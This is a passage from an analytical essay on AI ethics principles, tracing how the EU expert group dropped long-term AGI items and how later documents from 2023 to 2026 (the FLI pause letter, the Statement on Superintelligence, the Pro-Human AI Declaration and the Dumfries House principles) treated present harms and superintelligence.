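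The difference is therefore partly due to who voted. FLI invited the Asilomar attendees and had funded some of their research on AI safety. The Commission wanted a group that represented companies, consumers, trade unions and universities. A professor at Asilomar answered only for herself, but a trade association's representative has to defend each sentence to the association's members.

The EU group left out the long-term items even though at least three of its members had thought about these questions in some depth. Jaan Tallinn was a founder of FLI and a sponsor of its conference, FLI had interviewed Francesca Rossi of IBM about the Asilomar principles, and Metzinger was also a member. Tallinn's presence was not enough to get the items included, which suggests that FLI's influence alone does not explain why they were in the Asilomar list.

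The wording may also have mattered. The EU draft was as full of conditions as the Asilomar list, and its footnote on consciousness begins with what would follow "should the development of artificial consciousness be possible". But the draft put AGI beside consciousness and moral agents, two topics the Asilomar participants never had to vote on. Consciousness especially concerned Metzinger, who in 2021 proposed a worldwide ban until 2050 on research that aims to create it. Members willing to accept a cautious sentence about self-improvement may have objected to one about suffering machines. It's unclear whether anyone proposed keeping AGI in the main text and dropping the other two examples.

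The two texts also had different purposes. People signed the Asilomar list to show support for an outlook, and signing did not oblige them to do anything. The EU group wanted companies to adopt its guidelines, and in the draft it promised them a way to endorse the text formally. Its members also hoped to use ethics to "develop a unique brand of AI" for Europe. Metzinger, who supported this idea, explained it to the German magazine Forschung & Lehre (2021). He said Europe had already lost the technological race to China and the United States in some areas, but trustworthy AI could become its selling point if people could not trust the technology from those countries.

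A footnote about how the most advanced AI might lose its human values fits poorly with a brand called "Trustworthy AI". Bias and surveillance also make AI look bad, but a company can advertise that its product avoids them, whereas no company in 2019 could advertise that it had solved the alignment of superintelligence. The OpenAI Charter shows that this argument has limits, because OpenAI made the danger of AGI part of its public identity. But OpenAI was trying to build AGI, and most of the European companies that the Commission hoped to persuade were not.

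Merging earlier lists may have removed more long-term items than any argument in a meeting, because a subject that appears on only one list can disappear without anyone objecting to it. Of the six lists that AI4People combined, Asilomar's was probably the only one with principles on superintelligence. When AI4People merged the lists into five principles, the rule on self-improving systems became a case of "do no harm". The EU group then wrote its own paragraph under that heading and filled it with examples of discrimination, manipulation, political polarisation and environmental damage.

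The Beijing AI Principles are an exception to any simple rule about consensus, because universities and an industry league endorsed a text that includes a principle on superintelligence. That principle required very little of the endorsers, however. The EU paragraph on regular assessments required just as little, and it was also kept.

### Industry's preferences

Companies had enough votes to shape the EU text. Klöver and Fanta counted 23 members from companies such as Nokia, Google, Airbus and IBM, or 26 including trade associations, which was half of the group. They counted only four ethics experts, and ten members from consumer and civil rights organisations. SAP, the German software company, was in effect represented three times, by an employee, its trade association, and the group's chairman, who sat on SAP's supervisory board.

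Industry-friendly organisations also disliked the draft's tone. The Center for Data Innovation (2019), a think tank that generally opposes heavy regulation of data and AI, told the group that European students would avoid careers in AI if people demonised the developers. It accepted discussion of legitimate concerns but did not want the guidelines to "encourage alarmists to delay progress". That comment could easily apply to a passage on machines escaping human control, but it may equally have been about face recognition.

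According to Times Higher Education, Metzinger made a broader accusation when he told university leaders in Paris that companies organise ethical debates to postpone or avoid regulation. He called this "ethics washing" and wanted universities to take the discussion back.

If companies behave as he described, they should have been happy to keep the long-term part, because a debate about conscious machines can go on for decades without affecting any product. The red lines on face recognition and citizen scoring were a much greater threat to sales in 2019. Industry representatives reportedly fought the red lines, while the reported threats over the long-term part came from two academics. On the available evidence, industry's influence explains the loss of the red lines much better than the shrinking of the long-term part.

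Other companies and their leaders had accepted such items. The heads of several AI laboratories signed the Asilomar list, and the OpenAI Charter is almost entirely about long-term issues. But Google left AGI out of its 2018 principles, even though it owned DeepMind. Metzinger blamed industry for weakening a text that mentioned long-term risks, while Blue and Hogan thought the Asilomar list, which also covers such risks, strengthened industry's control over AI policy. Companies probably care more about whether a document requires anything of them than whether it mentions AGI.

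The Commission also had its own preferences. Two of the group's ethicists complained in 2020 that it had not listened to its own experts when it published a White Paper on AI that February. Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* records their disappointment with the White Paper, which many members found too vague. Even a much stronger paragraph on AGI might not have made it into the legislation that followed.

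### The belief that AGI was remote

Many drafters thought AGI was too far away to deserve a principle. The EU group wrote in its draft that AGI, machine consciousness and artificial moral agents "still seem to belong to the very distant future". Floridi had gone further in the magazine *Aeon* in 2016, calling true AI logically possible but "utterly implausible". The White House concluded the same year that fear of superintelligence should have little influence on policy.

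The British House of Lords took a similar line in practice. Its Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence published *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?* in April 2018 and concentrated on the narrow AI that companies were already selling. The committee proposed five principles for an AI code, on the common good, intelligibility and fairness, data rights, education, and harm. None mentions AGI, but the last is that AI should never be given the "autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive human beings". Taken literally, it would rule out both autonomous weapons and a superintelligence with the power to destroy people, and it is stricter than anything in the Asilomar list.

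"Remote" can mean late or improbable, and the two meanings support different conclusions. If a member of the EU group believed that AGI would certainly come, but only after 40 years, she could reasonably leave it for a later edition, since the members called the guidelines a "living document" that would need regular updates. Postponing it works only if someone notices in time that AGI is no longer 40 years away, which is a good argument for the regular assessments the group kept. This would not have satisfied the German scientists who criticised Asilomar, because they wanted every safeguard ready beforehand, and safeguards may take decades to develop.

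A member who thought AGI improbable needed a different argument. In the draft, the group had already answered that an unlikely event can still deserve attention if the harm would be very high. Someone who accepts that reasoning can leave AGI out only if its probability is tiny or if work done now would not reduce it. Nobody in the group published a probability, so it is impossible to say how many members had this objection and how many found the subject embarrassing.

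The belief that the long-term issues were remote cannot fully explain why they were left out, because people who held it also wrote and signed texts that covered them. Yann LeCun held it and signed the Asilomar list, and the White House officials held it and still recommended watching for milestones. The members of the EU group also held it when they wrote a draft that covered these issues. The belief did make the issues easy to drop once someone objected.

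### Keeping attention on present harms

Many ethics scholars also thought that talk of superintelligence drew attention away from people AI was already harming, which gave them a reason to leave the subject out. In *There is a blind spot in AI research*, published in *Nature* in October 2016, Kate Crawford, who was a guest at Asilomar, and the law professor Ryan Calo argued that fears about AI's future impacts were distracting researchers from the real risks of systems already in use. Floridi's essay in *Aeon* had likewise treated worry about superintelligent machines as a distraction from real problems.

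Press coverage of the Asilomar list gave the worry some basis. The list's longest group of principles covers subjects such as privacy and responsibility, but newspapers wrote mostly about killer robots. A drafter who had spent nine months on discrimination and consent could expect one paragraph on conscious machines to dominate the headlines, and could want that paragraph removed without thinking AGI was impossible.

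However, the EU drafts don't show a trade-off between the two subjects. The long-term part took up less than a page, with four footnotes, and no present harm gained a red line when that part shrank. Metzinger had worked for both the red lines and the long-term part, and lost both. If the two subjects had been competing for attention, cutting one should have helped the other.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, later tested the claim about distraction. Their paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total, and registered their predictions and methods in advance. Some participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk. Others read headlines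 about its immediate effects on society, such as bias, or about its benefits. The researchers then asked participants how worried they were about the different dangers.

The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, so the headlines did not distract them from those harms. Participants in general cared much more about immediate dangers than about existential ones. One alarming paragraph in an ethics document would therefore probably not have distracted the public from biased algorithms.

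The experiments are good evidence about what people feel soon after reading headlines, but they don't settle whether years of such headlines have the same effect. They also provide little evidence about competition for limited resources. A person can worry about two things at once, but a parliamentary committee can't spend the same morning on both superintelligence and welfare algorithms, and a foundation can give each grant only once. Crawford and Calo were writing about researchers, while the experiments tested members of the public. Testing whether attention to long-term risks takes resources from present harms would require following grants, hearings and staff over several years.

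### Attempts to mend the split

By the time the EU group was finishing its work, some scholars were arguing that the two camps should not be separate. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge called the division a mistake and said the connections between the two sets of concerns deserved more attention. Some present problems may grow as systems become more capable, and the rules people adopt now are likely to shape later ones. If that's right, a committee on present harms is already doing part of the long-term work.

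Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone looked more closely at the words. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), they pointed out that people use "near-term" and "long-term" for at least four different distinctions:

- capabilities, or whether the concern is about present or future AI systems;
- impacts, or whether the consequences are immediate or reach into the far future;
- certainty, or how well people understand the danger;
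- extremity, or whether the concern is with harms of any size or only with the most extreme ones.

These can differ in practice, as three of the EU group's concerns show. The entries in the table are rough judgements for 2019, and the two scholars did not make them.

| Concern | Capabilities | Consequences | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizen scoring | Present | Immediate, but could last for generations | Fairly high | Large |
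| Autonomous weapons | Present or close | Immediate, but could change warfare for good | Medium | Possibly extreme |
| Self-improving AGI | Future | Possibly permanent | Low | Extreme |

Citizen scoring would be a long-term risk from a simple technology if it helped a government stay in power for a century. The EU group classed it as a present concern and reserved "longer-term" for future capabilities, as the Asilomar drafters mostly did. A committee that had used the four distinctions could have asked which long-lasting or irreversible harms present systems might cause, so the discussion of long-term risk would not have depended entirely on AGI. Members who thought AGI was science fiction might have accepted that question, but it would not have satisfied Metzinger, who also wanted a discussion of future machines.

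Charlotte Stix, who had coordinated the EU's expert group, and Matthijs Maas proposed a way to cooperate without settling the argument. Their paper, *Bridging the gap* (2021), borrows the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on a practice while disagreeing about why it is right. For example, one person may want independent experts to test AI systems before release because the systems may discriminate, and another because they may escape control. Both can support a law that requires the tests.

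The Asilomar list already worked partly like this, most clearly in its Safety principle. The method works less well when people's reasons lead them to want different specifics. The first person wants testers to examine how a hiring program treats minorities, and the second wants them to check whether a system can copy itself to another computer. If the budget covers only one of these tests, the two no longer agree. The method works best for things both camps need, such as access for outside researchers or a public office with technical staff.

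Several of the scholars who wrote about the split also tried to work with both sides. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and Maas were among six researchers who answered the Commission's consultation on its White Paper in June 2020. Their *Response to the European Commission's consultation on AI* (Belfield, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2020) discusses high-risk applications, mandatory requirements and conformity assessments, the checks a product must pass before it can be sold. These ordinary tools of product regulation can later apply to more capable systems, provided legislators don't define "high-risk" by a fixed list of present uses.

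Research suggests that such cooperation between the two communities is still unusual. In *Mind the Gap!* (2025), Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller studied 6,442 papers from twelve major conferences on machine learning and language processing between 2020 and 2025. They sorted the papers into AI safety, which they associated with very capable systems, deception and existential risk, and AI ethics, which they associated with present harms and social bias. When they looked at who had written papers together, they found that over 80% of collaborations were within a single community.

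The 80% figure has to be compared with the share expected if researchers chose their co-authors at random, which depends on the size of the two communities. If the communities were equal in size, half of all collaborations would stay inside one community. If one community had 90% of the researchers, 82% would (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). So the 80% figure alone doesn't prove that the researchers avoid each other. People also write papers with colleagues who study the same problem, so a low number of joint papers doesn't have to mean hostility.

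Roytburg and Miller found that about 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the communities. When they removed a small number of the connecting authors, the separation increased sharply. Contact between the fields therefore depended on a few people, who might change jobs or lose interest. The study covers technical conferences, so it would mostly miss philosophers and lawyers who publish elsewhere, including many of the people who draft ethics guidelines.

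The labels can also make the two fields seem further apart than they are. In *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and found that much AI safety research addresses practical problems in existing systems, such as robustness to unusual inputs, and need not involve existential risk. They worried that if people equate safety with existential risk, researchers who reject that concern will stay away from the field. On this evidence, the EU group's requirement of "technical robustness and safety" already covers much of what safety researchers do. A committee could have added a sentence about more capable systems to that requirement without asking anyone to believe in superintelligence.

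## New letters and lists that combine the two agendas, 2023 to 2026

The long-term items reappeared in prominent public documents in March 2023, four years after the EU's expert group moved AGI into a footnote. OpenAI had released ChatGPT the previous November and a stronger model, GPT-4, in mid-March. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) responded with an open letter that quoted one of the Asilomar principles. Unlike the 2017 list, the letter asked particular companies to stop doing something.

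### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) on 28 March, though the letter is dated 22 March. FLI staff wrote it after consulting Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the heads of several non-profits, according to FLI's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). The other signatories first saw the text when FLI asked them to sign, so they had even less influence over it than the Asilomar guests had over the principles. By August 2026 the letter had 31,810 signatures, more than five times as many as the principles.

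FLI built its case on principle 20, Importance, which it credited to the "widely-endorsed" Asilomar list. That principle doesn't tell anyone what to do if people fail to plan for advanced AI. FLI turned it into a demand in four steps:

1. Advanced AI could change the history of life on Earth, and people should plan for it accordingly.
2. They are not doing so, because the laboratories are in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that nobody can understand, predict or reliably control.
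3. People should develop powerful systems only once they are confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable. The larger the possible effects, the more confident they should be.
4. All laboratories should therefore stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, publicly and verifiably. If they won't, governments should impose a moratorium.

The argument depends mostly on step 3, which is not on the 2017 list. Someone who signed in 2017 could accept steps 1 and 2 and conclude that governments should pay for more safety research while training continued. Step 3 puts the burden of proof on developers, much as the German scientists who criticised the Asilomar list had wanted in 2018.

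FLI wanted the laboratories to spend the six months agreeing on safety protocols that would make their systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". In a footnote it claimed ample legal precedent for this standard, but the OECD principles it quoted set a much lower one, that AI systems should not pose "unreasonable safety risk". Most people think the risk of driving a car is reasonable, but nobody could prove beyond reasonable doubt that a given car will never hurt anyone. The OECD principles were also non-binding, so they are weak legal precedent.

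The letter also covered some near-term issues. FLI first asked whether people should let machines flood the media with propaganda and automate away all the jobs, then asked about nonhuman minds that might replace humanity. It called for watermarks on synthetic media, liability for harm caused by AI, and institutions to cope with economic disruption, as well as tracking of large pools of computing power. The call for liability went further than the moral responsibility in principle 9. Like the Asilomar list, the letter did not mention bias or discrimination.

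FLI cited the genetic engineers' moratorium as proof that a pause could work. Blue and Hogan noted that FLI had reversed the biologists' order by publishing its principles first and asking for a halt years later. In 1974 the biologists asked colleagues to join them in giving up experiments, whereas most of the 2023 signatories were not training models anywhere near the size of GPT-4, so they had no such work of their own to pause.

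### The reply and FLI's answer

FLI cited a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, known as "Stochastic Parrots", to support the claim that AI poses profound risks. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote the paper, answered the letter on 31 March. DAIR (2023), Gebru's research institute, published their statement.

They agreed with some of the recommendations, including watermarking, and with FLI's statement that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". But they thought fearmongering and hype overshadowed these points.

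- **Harms.** The letter, they wrote, dealt with none of the harms already under way: exploited workers and stolen data, a flood of synthetic media, and power concentrated in a few hands.
- **Agency.** Talk of "powerful digital minds" leads people to trust the machines too much and to blame them for what their builders do.
- **Who decides.** Academics who depend on Silicon Valley for money should not settle these questions either. The people most affected should have a say, such as artists whose work companies take and workers traumatised by filtering a model's outputs.

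They wanted regulation that would force companies to document and disclose their training data and model designs, and would make the builders accountable for their products' output.

The claim that the letter dealt with none of the current harms is too strong, since FLI had asked about propaganda and recommended the same watermarks that the four authors supported. They are right that it left out exploited workers and stolen data. The pause would also have done little for the people they listed, because FLI confirmed that it did not cover systems already on the market. A worker filtering ChatGPT's outputs could have expected to keep doing the same work for those six months.

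FLI replied the same day. It said that discrimination and bias, misinformation, the concentration of economic power, effects on labour and damage to the environment were harms that deserved work, and that it had supported the EU's AI Act and other measures against them. "These are not mutually exclusive challenges," it wrote. To people who saw AGI as hype, it said that AI systems were growing more powerful and "we don't know their upper bound", a point close to principle 19, Capability Caution.

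This answers the accusation that FLI did not care about present harms, but it doesn't fully answer the criticism of the letter, because people signed the letter and not the FAQ. If FLI considered bias a serious harm, it could have added a sentence saying so to the letter, which 30,000 people signed.

Other researchers FLI had cited also complained. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. FLI suggested measuring power by the amount of computation used in training, but OpenAI had not published that figure for GPT-4. Max Tegmark, FLI's president, told Reuters that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously, and that citing someone did not mean they endorsed the whole letter.

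One objection came from Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, who had co-written a paper arguing that AI already in use could influence decisions on climate change, nuclear war and other existential threats. "AI does not need to reach human-level intelligence to exacerbate those risks," she told Reuters. On her account, someone worried about extinction could still want to address the systems of 2023 first, which a pause on stronger models would not affect.

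FLI may have learned from the quarrel. That October it published a joint letter with Encode Justice, a youth organisation working on AI policy, calling for three American policies. The letter was subtitled "On Addressing Both Present Harms and Emerging Threats".

### Governments take up catastrophic risk

The one-sentence statement on extinction appeared in between, on 30 May 2023. It compared the danger from AI with pandemics and nuclear war but did not mention present harms. More than 350 people signed it, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind (Goudarzi 2023, *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*).

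Governments followed in the autumn:

- **United States.** President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required certain companies to tell the government about training runs and tests of advanced models that could threaten national security, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2023), a foreign policy think tank. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.
- **G7.** The group of seven large economies published a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, which covered both self-replicating models and harmful bias.
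- **Bletchley.** The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which 28 countries supported, opens with human rights and inclusive growth and goes on to warn of possible catastrophic harm from the most capable models.

These texts mostly concerned existing or upcoming models, so they did not reverse the White House's 2016 position on superintelligence, but governments had now signed documents that mentioned catastrophic risk.

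### The Statement on Superintelligence

FLI's next major letter, in October 2025, was much shorter than the pause letter. It is a single demand for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which nobody should lift until two conditions hold. There must be "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably", and there must be "strong public buy-in". FLI's press release, Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, gives the text. (Its date, 27 March 2026, is some five months after the launch.)

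The statement had 134,015 signatures by August 2026, more than 20 times as many as the Asilomar list. Bengio, Russell and Geoffrey Hinton signed, as did Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist; Susan Rice, Obama's former national security adviser; Prince Harry; and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt signed both the statement and the Asilomar principles. Nobody named in the release was then running a leading AI company.

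The 2025 statement's demand reverses the 2017 default, much as Malte Rehbein, one of the German critics, had wanted. If 60 of 100 experts think superintelligence is safe to develop and 40 do not, the statement keeps the ban in place, whereas the Asilomar method would not produce one.

The second condition also gives the public a veto it did not have at Asilomar. People could refuse superintelligence even if scientists unanimously agreed that it was safe. But FLI set no numerical threshold for either condition and did not name anyone to judge whether they are met, so a government that adopted the statement would have to decide both.

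Signatories read the conditions in opposite ways. Bengio spoke of what scientists must do "to safely advance toward superintelligence", which implies that he could accept it one day. The actor Stephen Fry said that superintelligence would by definition be beyond human understanding or control, which would mean the conditions could never be met. Russell said that the statement was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and simply required adequate safety measures. Principle 23, Common Good, had allowed the same range of readings in 2017.

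The definition of superintelligence matters more here than it did in 2017, because a prohibition has to specify what it covers. The press release defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at *most* cognitive tasks. The statement's introduction, as quoted in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* (thezvi), describes systems that significantly outperform all humans on *essentially all* of them. A system that outperformed everyone at two thirds of these tasks would be prohibited under the first definition but not the second.

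The introduction also mentions people losing their economic role, freedoms, civil liberties and dignity, as well as national security risks and possible extinction. FLI presents all of these as consequences of superintelligence, though some sound like near-term issues. The statement does not address people who had already lost jobs to simple programs in 2025.

FLI published a poll with it, in which 64% of Americans asked thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. Tegmark summed this up as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", which overstates the result because the 95% included everyone who was undecided or gave some other answer. The 64% is the better figure to cite, although it comes from a campaigner's poll.

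The statement is not binding. It does not specify which government should impose the prohibition or how one country could enforce it on a laboratory in another.

### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

In 2026 FLI returned to a long list of principles with the Pro-Human AI Declaration. Participants wrote it in several workshops, and a coalition ratified it in New Orleans in January. FLI announced it on 4 March in Hardin (2026), *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition*. The published text has 33 principles, which matches FLI's count, though news reports such as Dawn's said 34.

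Altman and Elon Musk had both been at Asilomar, but in 2026 FLI deliberately left out industry leaders like them and invited unions, religious groups and civil society organisations, according to Ground News' summary of press coverage, *Future of Life Institute Releases Pro-Human AI Declaration*. This partly addresses the old criticism about industry's influence, but it also meant that the people who would have to obey the principles had not agreed to them.

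Organisations that endorsed it include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the conservative Institute for Family Studies, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the progressive group Public Citizen. FLI's list of endorsers later grew to several hundred entries, though some appear twice and one reads only "Self". Individual endorsers include Bannon, Rice, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, the economist Daron Acemoğlu, and Asilomar signatories such as Bengio, Russell and Roman Yampolskiy.

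*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) has 33 principles in five groups: human control, concentration of power, the human experience, liberty, and companies' responsibility. Most apply to products already on sale. These call for tests of chatbots for effects on suicidal users, labels on AI-generated content, and a ban on manipulating children through emotional attachment. About six concern very capable systems or irreversible change. The declaration reuses some Asilomar sentences almost word for word and tightens others.

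| Subject | Asilomar list, 2017 | Pro-Human Declaration, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Delegating decisions | People choose how and whether to delegate | The same sentence, plus authority to override the system |
| Failures | People can find out why harm occurred | Why it occurred, and who is responsible |
| Personal data | Control of data people generate | Access, correction and deletion, including what companies infer |
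| Liberty | No unreasonable loss through use of personal data | No loss at all |
| Self-improvement | Strict controls on systems designed for it | No systems that can do it autonomously |
| Superintelligence | Only for shared ideals and all humanity | Prohibited until consensus and public buy-in |

The data principle covers the inferences that principle 12 largely left out. But it provides for deletion from "AI training sets", not from models already trained on them.

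The self-improvement principle is the largest change. The declaration would bar laboratories from designing a system that improves itself autonomously, whatever the precautions. The word "autonomously" leaves room for a company whose AI writes most of the code for its successor while people supervise, and the declaration does not specify how much supervision is enough.

The prohibition on superintelligence comes from the 2025 statement, with one small change. Scientists must now agree that superintelligence *can* be developed safely, where the statement had "will". The new condition is easier to satisfy, because proof that a safe method existed would be enough even if the leading laboratory planned to ignore that method.

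One principle is harder to interpret. Under it, AI systems must not receive legal personhood, and nobody should design a system that deserves it. The second half resembles the worry about conscious machines that the EU's group cut from its main text in 2019. If a company built such a system anyway, the system would deserve legal personhood, but the first half would still forbid granting it.

The declaration is long, but it has no principle on bias or discrimination, on the environment, or on autonomous weapons other than weapons of mass destruction. FLI had listed the first two among AI's present harms in its 2023 FAQ. The organisers have not explained the omissions. A likely reason is that a coalition stretching from Bannon to progressive Democrats could agree on children and monopolies more easily than on race or climate. The 90% rule had similarly kept disputed subjects off the Asilomar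 list, although the participants there disagreed more about technology than about party politics. The declaration also does not mention extinction. Its most severe item is criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause "catastrophic harm".

Public support may be slightly higher for the near-term half of the declaration. In a poll of 1,004 likely voters reported on the declaration's website, 73% wanted children protected from manipulative AI and 69% wanted superintelligence prohibited until proven safe. The four-point gap means little, because FLI tested its own wording and used online panels.

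In the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) PDF version, the signatories "agree with the spirit" of the principles, which is a looser commitment than endorsing every sentence. One endorser, the Project Liberty Institute, added a note that some provisions on liability and competition would need more work. The document doesn't bind endorsers to act, but many of its principles are written for legislators, which was not true of the 2017 list. FLI backed the principles with an advertising campaign of up to $8 million in five states. Dawn reported that critics in Silicon Valley and the White House describe FLI's work as "doomerism" that would help China.

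### What Meredith Whittaker's endorsement shows

Meredith Whittaker, now president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, endorsed the declaration. Blue and Hogan had listed her as absent in 2017, although she was a guest.

She is a leading critic of the AI industry, yet she endorsed a text that includes a prohibition on superintelligence and was published by an organisation known for its concern with extinction. That would have been hard to predict from the exchange of March 2023.

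Her signature doesn't show that she now believes superintelligence is near or accepts FLI's priorities. The declaration covers privacy, monopolies and corporate liability at length, and someone who cares about those subjects can agree with its spirit while thinking the superintelligence principle harmless or unnecessary. Yann LeCun's signature on the Asilomar principles in 2017 was a similar case.

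One endorsement also does not represent a whole field. FLI's press release names none of the other critics on Blue and Hogan's list, and the endorsing organisations include neither DAIR nor AI Now, which Whittaker co-founded. There is no principle on biased systems, the one Gebru and Joy Buolamwini would have had most reason to look for.

### The Dumfries House Principles

The most recent list again involved AI companies. In September 2026 King Charles III gathered AI executives at Dumfries House, a country house in Scotland. Over the next few weeks the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that works on international relations, led confidential discussions on a set of principles. It published ten principles on 4 December, the day the king held a reception at Buckingham Palace. IT-Online (2026) reported that the aim was not to prescribe a regulatory system.

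Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon sent representatives, and Hassabis attended in person. According to the news site Freedom Bunker, the companies helped draft the text and the BBC reported that they had agreed to it, but none had formally signed it. Royal sources cited the companies' drafting work and attendance as evidence of voluntary support. There is no reporting requirement or means of enforcement.

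On present harms, the principles state that AI should serve people and the environment, that its benefits and burdens should be shared fairly, and that it should be "safe, honest and transparent by design". They also call for work that contributes to human dignity, as an Associated Press report in Gulf News noted. Neither the Asilomar list nor the Pro-Human Declaration included the environment, which probably appears here partly because the king has campaigned on it for decades.

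The strictest Dumfries principle requires people to make any decision to kill, to convict, or to deny someone care or liberty, rather than just sign off on it as a formality. This goes well beyond principle 8 of the Asilomar list, which covers explanations for court decisions. A judge who jailed every defendant that COMPAS, the American scoring program, marked as high-risk would satisfy principle 8 if the company explained its scores, but would break the Dumfries rule. The rule also in effect opposes fully autonomous weapons, which the 2017 list does not do.

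Under the 2026 principles, developers should address AI's "potential existential risks", and international agreement should set red lines on biological weapons, AI that copies itself without human direction, and attacks on critical systems. In 2019 industry representatives had reportedly got the term "red lines" removed from the EU's ethics guidelines, but some of the largest AI companies helped to write the 2026 text, which accepts the idea. They gave up little by doing so, since the lines would take effect only once governments had negotiated them. The reported principles do not include a prohibition on superintelligence.

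The companies' representatives wanted different things. At the September meeting, Jensen Huang of Nvidia argued that safe deployment was each company's responsibility, not a matter for a coordinated pause. Days later he told the journalist Ezra Klein that if laboratories could not make their models safe, "we have to shut the labs down".

The table sets the three recent documents beside the 2017 list.

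| | Asilomar, 2017 | Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | Pro-Human Declaration, 2026 | Dumfries House, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 23 principles | One demand | 33 principles | 10 principles |
| AI companies' part | Leaders and staff drafted and signed as individuals | None named | Organisers left their leaders out | Helped to draft, reportedly did not sign |
| Present harms | Privacy, shared benefit, court decisions | None in the demand | Privacy, children, monopolies, liability | Work, environment, fair sharing |
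| Self-replicating AI | Strict controls | Not covered | Nobody should design it | Red line, once states agree |
| Superintelligence | Conditions on its purpose | Prohibited for now | Prohibited for now | No prohibition reported |
| Enforcement | None | None | None, but calls for laws | None |

The two documents that include a prohibition are also the two that the companies had no part in. This is probably both because companies weaken whatever they help to write and because outsiders find it easy to forbid things they would never build. The Dumfries text is more likely to influence a laboratory's conduct in the short run, because the laboratory's own staff worked on it. A breach would embarrass the laboratory, though less than if its chief executive had signed.

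James Arroyo, Ditchley's director, called the principles "the beginning not the end of the AI story". The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wanted to go further. Britain was about to take over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies, and he told a parliamentary committee that he hoped world leaders would ratify a global agreement on AI at the Manchester summit in November 2027.

### The other Asilomar principles

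A separate set of Asilomar principles, which people may confuse with the 2017 list, appeared in June 2026. *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) sets out seven principles that followed a conference on the same grounds on 8 and 9 April. More than 100 experts took part, but the conference's secretariat adopted the text based on their discussions. No principle needed approval from 90% of the participants, and a reader cannot assume that any particular participant agrees with the text.

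The secretariat addressed a narrower subject. It wanted AI never to initiate or authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and people to remain able to overrule it even under severe time pressure. It said new warning and command systems should go into service only if shown to lower the risk of nuclear use. It also wanted developers to assess new capabilities before release, and their legal and financial obligations to reflect "the overriding priority of preventing extinction risks".

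The extinction risks in these principles come from nuclear and biological weapons, which the secretariat notes are older than AI. The principles do not mention superintelligence or self-improvement. Under them, a program that wrongly reported a missile launch would be a catastrophic danger even if it could do nothing else, which is close to Dori-Hacohen's 2023 point. The seven principles also include protecting privacy in monitoring systems and extending AI's benefits to all of humanity.

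## Signatories and their companies on racing and self-improvement since 2018

Two of the Asilomar principles are specific enough to be compared with what AI companies did later. Under principle 5, teams should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Under principle 22, systems designed to improve themselves rapidly must be subject to "strict safety and control measures". In 2017 no such system existed. By late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, were publishing figures on how much of their research their own AI did.

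Signing the principles did not bind the signatories' employers, and neither Anthropic nor Elon Musk's xAI existed in 2017. Only a few signatories later had the power to decide how fast a laboratory developed AI.

### Signatories who run laboratories

Musk signed the principles in 2017 and left OpenAI in 2018. In March 2023 he signed the Future of Life Institute's pause letter, and that July he announced xAI, which set out to build the kind of system the pause was meant to halt. Starting a competitor doesn't breach principle 5, which restricts carelessness rather than competition. xAI's record on safety reports is more relevant to the principle. In July 2025 it released its model Grok 4 without a system card, the account of safety tests that other leading laboratories normally publish with a new model. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised the omission, and xAI published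 a card some weeks later.

Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, whose founders said they would release no product before they had a safe superintelligence. Without product deadlines, the company has less reason to hurry. But it is also another lab trying to build superintelligence, and it publishes so little that outsiders can't judge how careful it is.

Demis Hassabis, who still runs Google DeepMind, supported a call to slow down in September 2026, saying it pointed "towards the right path forward", according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development*. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). These dates don't suggest that Google slowed down, though they can't show on their own whether it cut corners.

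It is unclear whether Sam Altman of OpenAI or Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the principles, so their conduct is evidence about two important companies but perhaps not about signatories.

### Competition and cooperation

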